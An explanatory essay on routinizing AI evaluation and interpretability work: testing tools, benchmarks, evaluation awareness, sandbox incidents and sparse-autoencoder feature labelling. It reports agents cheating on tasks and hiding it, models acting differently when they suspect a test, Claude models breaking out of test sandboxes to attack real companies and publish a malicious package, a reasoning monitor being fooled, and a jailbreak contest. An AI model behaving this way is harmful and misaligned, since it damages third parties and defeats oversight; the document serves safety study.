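Somebody has to look at the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 of them in an early case study and found refusals and tool-use faults, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Many transcripts ran to the equivalent of dozens of pages. At half an hour each, reading them all would take one person about 3,200 hours, or nearly two working years. Testers therefore let AI models do most of the reading and pass doubtful cases to people.

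| Step | How routine it is | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk and the measure | Hardly at all | Senior researchers |
| Specifying tasks | Partly | Researchers and paid contributors |
| Building environments | Mostly | Engineers and specialist firms |
| Collecting human attempts | Mostly, though slow and expensive | Paid professionals from outside the field |
| Elicitation | Partly, with no clear stopping point | Experienced engineers and researchers |
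| Running | Almost entirely | Software |
| Grading | Almost entirely when a program can test the result | Software, AI judges, some people |
| Checking transcripts | Increasingly | AI models, then people |
| Interpretation | Hardly at all | A few experts |

These ratings are judgements, but the pattern resembles the genome pipeline. The middle steps are routine, and people with more training handle the beginning and the end.

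### Inspect and its shared collection

Testing organizations once had to write their own software for running models, recording their actions and scoring them. UK AISI built a general version, Inspect, and released it for free. Inspect includes ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having one model grade another. Others can add new elicitation or scoring methods as separate packages. By UK AISI's count, more than 240 people have contributed to the main program.

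Over 200 evaluations come ready to run on Inspect. Many belong to Inspect Evals, a shared collection that had just over 70 in 2025. Much of the work on the collection consists of rewriting tests described in research papers so that anyone can run them with Inspect. This is a good production task because the paper serves as a specification, and a contributor can check the new version against the published scores.

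*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how volunteers built evaluations in five-week groups, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. The volunteers spent a week getting started, then designed their version of an evaluation before writing it, and the manager and engineers reviewed each other's work. The 1988 committee on the human genome had thought three technicians per scientist was the limit. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the project manager was checking code rather than training researchers, which is also why one manager could look after so many engineers.

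Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and, according to the notes to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs of test runs that show the problem, which the maintainers use to judge how serious it is. Others can still list their own evaluations in a register that points to code kept elsewhere. The most likely reason for the change is that AI has made code very easy to write, while somebody still has to review it. Reviewers can inspect a log of a failure more quickly than a stranger's proposed fix.

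### Tests that AI models write and grade

Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to grade than hacking tasks, because no program can look up whether a reply was deceptive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has automated much of this work with two free tools. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model then plays the user and simulates any tools the situation requires, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. With Bloom, released that December, the researcher instead describes a behaviour, such as flattering a deluded user, and the tool generates the situations as well.

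AI judges' grades need checking against human ones. Anthropic had people score 40 Bloom transcripts and compared their rankings with the AI judges'. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, Opus 4.1's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. A rank correlation would also be the same if a judge marked every transcript two points too leniently. Such an error has little effect on a comparison of two models, but it matters a lot when deciding whether either is safe.

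Green calibrated phred, the program that scored DNA bases, in much the same way. But Green's test clones had a correct sequence, whereas human graders sometimes disagree about deception. Phred's scores also went wrong when the chemistry changed, and a judge's scores may go wrong when a new model misbehaves in a way that the 40 transcripts didn't include.

Gray Swan, a security company, works on a larger scale and publishes the results. At its launch in December 2026, the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tests, and included reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on each new model release and keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

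One of the 17 measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

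Differences that large are hard to explain by chance, but smaller ones are easier to explain that way. Twenty-five scenarios repeated five times would make 125 runs, so a single case of cheating would be 0.8%. The real number of runs is higher if some scenarios have several variants. Even so, the difference between Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, probably reflects only a handful of runs.

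Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from the public. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days to try to make 26 models break their rules. That is about 1,260 messages a person, so some of them presumably wrote scripts. The attacks succeeded 157,308 times, but only 1,179 people made one that worked. The contest needs no mentors. Gray Swan specifies what counts as a break, pays prizes and collects the attacks that work, much as a physicist could give scanners a list of events to look for without explaining the theory.

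### Tests that wear out

AI models keep changing, unlike human DNA, and a test that every model passes can no longer distinguish between them. METR published its original time horizons in March 2025, using tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. It later added longer tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has few tasks of that length, so the point where the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% depends largely on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

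In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find out quickly what the model could not do. METR didn't find a limit and concluded that it would need harder, production-quality tasks. But staff who watched the model work on an open-ended research task saw it choose poor measures of success and give weight to the wrong information, which they couldn't have learned from a pass mark alone.

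Longer tasks also need longer human attempts. If each task needs five attempts of 40 hours, 50 new tasks would take 10,000 hours, four times as many as METR's whole original set took. More funding can pay for those hours but can't shorten each attempt, and a stronger model may arrive before the last person finishes.

### Models that suspect a test

A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. A safety test is supposed to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use. If the model behaves well because its input looks like a test, the score may be accurate for the test but misleading about ordinary use.

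Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, more broadly, many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

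Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from the company's automated audits. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high, against 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

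A simple formula shows why the effect matters more than the percentage. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, b the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and c the rate when it suspects nothing. Testers will observe a rate of

wb + (1 − w)c

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, and misbehaves in 0.1% of the runs where it suspects one and 5% of the runs where it doesn't. Testers would see misbehaviour in about 0.3% of runs (0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5%). If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the real rate there would be close to 5%, or about 17 times as high. If the model misbehaved at the same rate whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicion wouldn't affect the results. Anthropic's published guidelines ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it.

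Running more tests only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading average. To estimate c, researchers have to find situations that the model believes are real, or vary how suspicious it is and see whether its behaviour changes. They may have to repeat this research for each new model, and it is tempting to skip because testers can keep running the old test with almost no effort.

### When the tests attacked real companies

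In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic staff then reviewed the records of 141,006 runs from the company's own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). They found a fourth the following month.

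The same outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests in all four incidents. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realized the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying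 and failing to abort its task.

These tests had plain defects by the standards of production work. Nobody had checked that the sandbox was sealed off from the internet, which can be as simple as trying to open a web page from inside it. Nobody was watching the runs live. The model's instructions contained false information about its surroundings and did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself, when it needed several.

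Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the runs ended. The first three incidents it found involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. Sampling worked for the genome project because errors were fairly common and a bad clone did no harm before it was inspected. A test that can damage a stranger's computer needs checking before it starts and while it runs.

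Even an attempt to search every transcript can miss some. The AI agent Anthropic used for the July search missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed them in August only because they were assembling files for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A quick first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

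The models' conduct was a separate failure. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's makers intend. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when given unambiguous proof.

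Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. A sealed sandbox would have prevented all four incidents, but Anthropic would not have discovered that its models could behave this way.

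UK AISI's accident was different because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then its standard practice in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. A technician who checked the setup against its specification would have passed it, because the flaw was in the specification. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and that by October it could resume most of the paused tests.

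Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow a set procedure. They confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, and have the model try to break out under close supervision. They also check that the task has a solution, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a workaround. The instructions must state prohibitions as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions of the environment. A monitor given the rules ends any run that breaks them. Trained staff who aren't researchers could do most of this. That is fairly encouraging for routinizing the work, since the tests went wrong partly because people ran them in volume before writing down and enforcing the routine steps.

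Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns automatic rewards. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every environment that the automatic checks flagged, and so many were flagged that a backlog built up. In the notation used for inspecting clones, rd had become too large. In April the company stopped all changes for about a month, wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, flagged over 10% of the environments, and recertified the ones it fixed. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

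### From test results to a judgement of risk

Someone has to decide what all the results mean, and test scores are only part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and no inspector could check the whole of it by comparing it with a specification. The argument consists of eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Four arguments support that claim, and only one comes from the company's alignment tests. The others concern its experience with earlier models and how it trains new ones.

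Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all at METR, reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

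The company and its reviewers therefore reached the same conclusion but disagreed about the reasons. The disagreement matters because the reviewers' reason will stop applying as models improve.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research and went much deeper into the company's private data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative from the published version. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

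Very few outsiders can do this work. In February and March 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which it describes in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. It can ask for narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, whereas it could have blocked the lightweight review entirely. (It removed nothing from that one.)

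Six people is a small number for a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts. Training more evaluators wouldn't by itself produce more deep reviews, because the company decides how many outsiders to trust with its secrets. Reviewers also need enough experience to question a company's reasoning in front of the people who wrote it. They get that experience through apprenticeships, and nobody has proposed a five-week course to train them.

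### Do standard tests save experts' time?

Standard tests are useful because they free experts for the hard steps. If software runs and scores 200 evaluations overnight, a senior researcher can spend the next day investigating whether the model suspected it was being tested.

Some evidence supports this. Apollo Research, an early specialist in tests for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months. It told UK AISI that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. Anthropic said that its first four sets of Bloom tests, covering 16 models, took only a few days to devise, refine and generate. Sharing a tool also spreads the design effort, D in the earlier break-even formula, over every organization that uses it.

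These statements come from a tool's makers or from a satisfied user they chose to quote, and they mainly concern engineering time. Saving months of an engineer's work is useful, but it eases a shortage of mentors only if some of that time would have come from people who can train or supervise others. That is quite possible at a small organization, where the same few people do everything.

METR's reports on new models suggest that experts have shifted their attention. When METR (2026) judged in the autumn that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier Claude model on tasks with checkable answers, it relied mainly on one demanding programming task, along with a questionnaire filled in by Anthropic and an interview with one of Anthropic's researchers. A simpler explanation for this shift is that standard tests could no longer distinguish strong models, so it's hard to credit those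 tests with freeing staff for interviews.

Production work can also create work for experts. Someone has to notice when any of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks stops measuring what it used to, and an easy-to-run new test produces thousands of transcripts, a few of which only a specialist can interpret. If a test saves a researcher ten hours of running and scoring but raises new questions that take six hours to answer, the net saving is four hours, although the answers may be worth more than the time spent on them.

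No testing organization seems to have published how its senior staff divided their hours before and after it adopted shared tools. An organization could measure this fairly easily by having senior staff log a few weeks of work against the nine steps, once now and again after its next major automation.

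## Interpretability tools and the mass labelling of model parts

Most evaluations study what a model writes and does. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and try to work out what those numbers represent. If they could do this reliably, they might catch a model that behaves well only because it detects signs that it is being tested.

Since 2023, researchers have turned part of interpretability into production work. Software can pick out millions of parts of a model, write a short label for each, and score the labels. The process works, but researchers still disagree about whether these labelled parts are the right thing to produce. In late 2026, one of the people who had started this work argued that much of the field had been studying the wrong parts.

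### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes thousands of numbers. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, called its activation, and it fires when its activation is large. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages that make it fire and look for what they have in common.

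Labelling individual neurons often gave puzzling results. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Many researchers accepted an explanation called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron belongs to many patterns. If that is right, the parts worth labelling are these patterns, which researchers call features.

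To find features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x from one place in the model and converts it into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up fixed patterns:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the pattern for feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. (Full versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

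loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets its size.

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) perfectly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for using two patterns and 0.1 for using one, so training favours the single pattern. If (0.6, 0.8) is the model's pattern for legal language, the autoencoder has found a concept that neither neuron would reveal alone. But the loss rewards any short description of the activity, whether or not it uses the model's own concepts.

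### How software labels a million features

An autoencoder's features are numbered but not labelled, so somebody has to find out what each one responds to. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its tools openly. Their autoencoders had up to 262,000 features, with fewer than 60 active on any one token.

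After training the autoencoder, researchers run a lot of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, mostly from the web. Even that was not enough to activate 15% of the 131,000 features in one autoencoder.

The software then shows a language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the relevant words marked, and asks it to describe the feature. One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label described movement or change, often a return.

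A label tends to be too narrow if the software picks only the passages that activate the feature most, and it can become too vague to be useful if the software samples the whole range. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

To score the label, a second language model uses it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. This test has several versions, and Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, as the judge and 100 passages per feature. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their passages and compared those ratings with the scores.

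| Test | What the judge does | Cost per million features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked words are the right ones | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compares numerical summaries of the label and the passage | About $500 | 0.32 |

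Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200, though at the token prices used in their other estimates it would cost more than $400. Checking the labels by fuzzing therefore costs at least 15 times as much as writing them. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that the pipeline could label 1.5 million features for $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The same work would probably cost less today, but some newer systems do much more for each label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests and refines them, and ranks the results.

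At these prices, nobody needs to repair a bad label. Users can ignore every feature whose label scores poorly, so even a high failure rate takes up hardly any expert time. But the features that are hard to label may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

The scores can also make a label seem more useful than it is. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, although a typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 relevant contexts. Suppose a label lets the judge classify 95% of both kinds correctly. In a million ordinary passages, the feature is active in 100, and the judge finds 95 of them but also raises about 50,000 false alarms. The feature is therefore active in only about one in 500 of the passages the judge flags. Such a label could help someone browse the features, but nobody could use it on its own to monitor for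 a rare danger.

Some features respond to almost no pattern in the preceding text. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the passages that activate it are hard to describe. They therefore tried changing features directly and scoring each label by how well it described the effect on the output. Features that did badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test, which suggests that some "unexplained" features had just been given the wrong kind of explanation.

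### From GPT-2 to 50 million features

Mass labelling began with neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation between predicted and real activations. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons well.

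Even the good scores were suspect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels that OpenAI's method was most confident about. These labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the labelled concepts.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to solve the problem. In October 2023 Anthropic used one to split a small model's activity into features that people found much easier to understand than its neurons. In announcing *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic described the next obstacle to understanding large models as engineering rather than science, in effect judging that the method was ready to scale up. Other companies agreed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling up autoencoders one of its two main goals, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

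Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so researchers elsewhere didn't have to train their own. It later released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Fudan University released a similar set for the Llama models, and Alibaba released one for the Qwen models.

Many people see these features through Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature, read its label and see the text that activates it. One page shows a GPT-2 feature with two machine-written labels, "mentions of low-cost products and services" and "references to low-cost products and services", the second of which was requested by a bot.

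Neuronpedia started as a game in which members of the public wrote the labels. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site gave up crowdsourcing to host autoencoders and tools for researchers. By then language models could write labels for a fraction of a cent, so there was little point in recruiting players. The site held four terabytes of data when Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that its code was free for anyone to use. By autumn 2026 it held more than five terabytes and let users search over 50 million features and similar patterns.

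Researchers trace circuits, which are chains of features that affect one another, to learn how a model gets from a question to an answer. A list of labelled features doesn't show this. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a circuit might run from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Anthropic released software that draws these chains as graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Two participants in its mentored fellowship, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built the library. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that five organizations published a joint review of the method in August 2025.

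Making one of these graphs used to require an expert who could combine several difficult software tools. On Neuronpedia, a newcomer can type a sentence, click a button and get a graph. They can also turn a feature up or down to see how the model's answer changes. They still have to decide whether the graph explains the answer, and Anthropic warns that such graphs only partly reveal the model's steps.

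It is hard to say how many people use these tools. Neuronpedia does not seem to publish a count of its users. In June 2025, a few weeks after the circuit tracer's release, Neuronpedia reported that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. Those could have come from hundreds of regular users or from thousands of people who tried it once.

### Google DeepMind tries the features on a real task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task people already wanted done. Some prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

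The team compared the features with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The team trained it on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few clean concepts would carry over to new situations better than thousands of raw numbers. Further training on chat data closed only about half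 the gap.

The autoencoder had lost some of the information. Linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations (x̂ in the formula above) did almost as well as before on familiar prompts, but their score fell by four or five percentage points on unfamiliar ones. An autoencoder can apparently rebuild most of a model's activity accurately and still leave out part of what matters for safety.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports similar results from two junior researchers in a MATS mentoring group. They repeatedly found promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare them with. They also concluded that reconstruction error, which developers had worked to reduce, may be a poor guide to whether an autoencoder is useful.

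Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. This judgment was significant because the same team had released Gemma Scope, but the team had several reasons to be cautious about it. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect list of features would do badly. Anthropic researchers had found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, and newer designs had fixed some faults.

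Smith and colleagues did find the features useful for spotting a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts were questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, so the autoencoder had helped the method it was being compared with. Another group found the same kind of fault more simply, by reading the passages that a linear probe scored highest.

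The best remaining argument for features is that a probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a danger nobody has thought of. Someone browsing a list of features might notice one that shouldn't be active. This is a good reason to keep the lists, but the argument is very hard to test, and a long list of plausible labels can give people false confidence that they would notice such a feature.

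### Good scores for meaningless parts

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of an untrained network with random weights.

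A label can be accurate even for a random network, because text has structure and the network passes some of it along. A feature may respond to the word "return", for example, without reflecting anything the model has learned. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. For mass labelling, an obvious control is to run the whole pipeline on an untrained copy of the model and see how much better the trained one does.

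Averages can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual score counts every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 90 features that are each active on one token in 10,000 and have perfect labels, and ten that are each active on one token in ten and make no sense. Its average score is 0.9, but if someone picks an active feature at random from ordinary text, the chance that it has a good label is less than 1%. A production manager who rewarded the average would get more and more features that are easy to label, much as critics of the Protein Structure Initiative said its centres preferred easy proteins.

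*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues against using label scores to judge autoencoders, because a low score may come from a badly written label. It proposes judging features directly from the passages that activate them. In one version, a judge sees several of these passages and one that doesn't activate the feature, and has to find the intruder. This tests whether the passages belong together without relying on a label, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

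### The return to neurons

The move to autoencoders depended on the belief that neurons were too mixed up to interpret. That belief began to weaken around the end of 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks described its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features did, and then traced circuits directly through those neurons.

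Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had the original idea of getting GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. That project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gives a much higher estimate for Qwen3-32B, a modern open model. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

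On this account, many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because their responses expand from a starting point. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated. Cammarata also blames poor tools. One program reported unrelated functions for a neuron about the *Titanic* because it analysed only earlier words and so didn't detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

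The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on the weakest activation an auditor counts and on what the auditor accepts as one job. For example, "Iy" and "do it yourself" could be one job or two. Two auditors could therefore report quite different percentages for the same neurons, which would be much less likely if they were sequencing the same stretch of DNA.

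In a companion study with firmer numbers, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and describe them. A judge given a description could tell passages that fired the neuron from random text 95% of the time. The descriptions were also good enough for someone to write text that fired a neuron more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. Random text is an easy comparison, as it was for autoencoder features, but the writing test is harder to pass by luck.

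Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own reassessment, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. By the old method it looks polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is John the Ripper. The machine-written label for this neuron describes only when it fires and doesn't mention John.

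Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This supports Cammarata less than it may seem to, because a neuron that added "cat" in one passage and "car" in another would pass their test without having one main job.

The neuron results also conflict with a 2024 comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who found that neurons scored well below autoencoder features even when they counted only the most active neurons. They used older models and labelled neurons by describing the text that activated them, the method that missed "John", so the labels may partly explain the low scores. A fair comparison would use the same model, agents and tests for neurons and features.

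Other researchers have started to check Goodfire's claims. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly as good as before. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest that explaining a single answer may take far fewer neurons. The group's own test of the 90% estimate was still to come at the end of November.

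testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares Goodfire's results with what interpretability was originally for, which was to explain and even anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody expected. A label that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. OpenAI had made the same point about its GPT-2 labels in 2023.

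The practical record of neurons so far looks rather like that of autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at other tasks, changing a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helping auditors find behaviours that somebody had hidden in a model. Neurons are also already part of the model, whereas an autoencoder has to be trained.

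### Sequencing had its four letters first

When the genome centres opened, everyone agreed that DNA was made of four bases. If two laboratories sequenced the same clone and got different results, at least one was wrong. Green could therefore calibrate phred against clones of known sequence.

Interpretability has no equivalent of those clones. Smith and colleagues say that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an autoencoder's with, and they doubt that such a list exists. Gemma Scope offers autoencoders with 16,000 and with 131,000 features for the same layer, and nothing about Gemma makes either number correct. In three years, researchers have moved from labelling neurons to labelling features, and some have moved back to neurons. Each change has meant starting the labels again, as does each new model. If mass production should wait until researchers agree on what to produce,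 mass labelling began too early.

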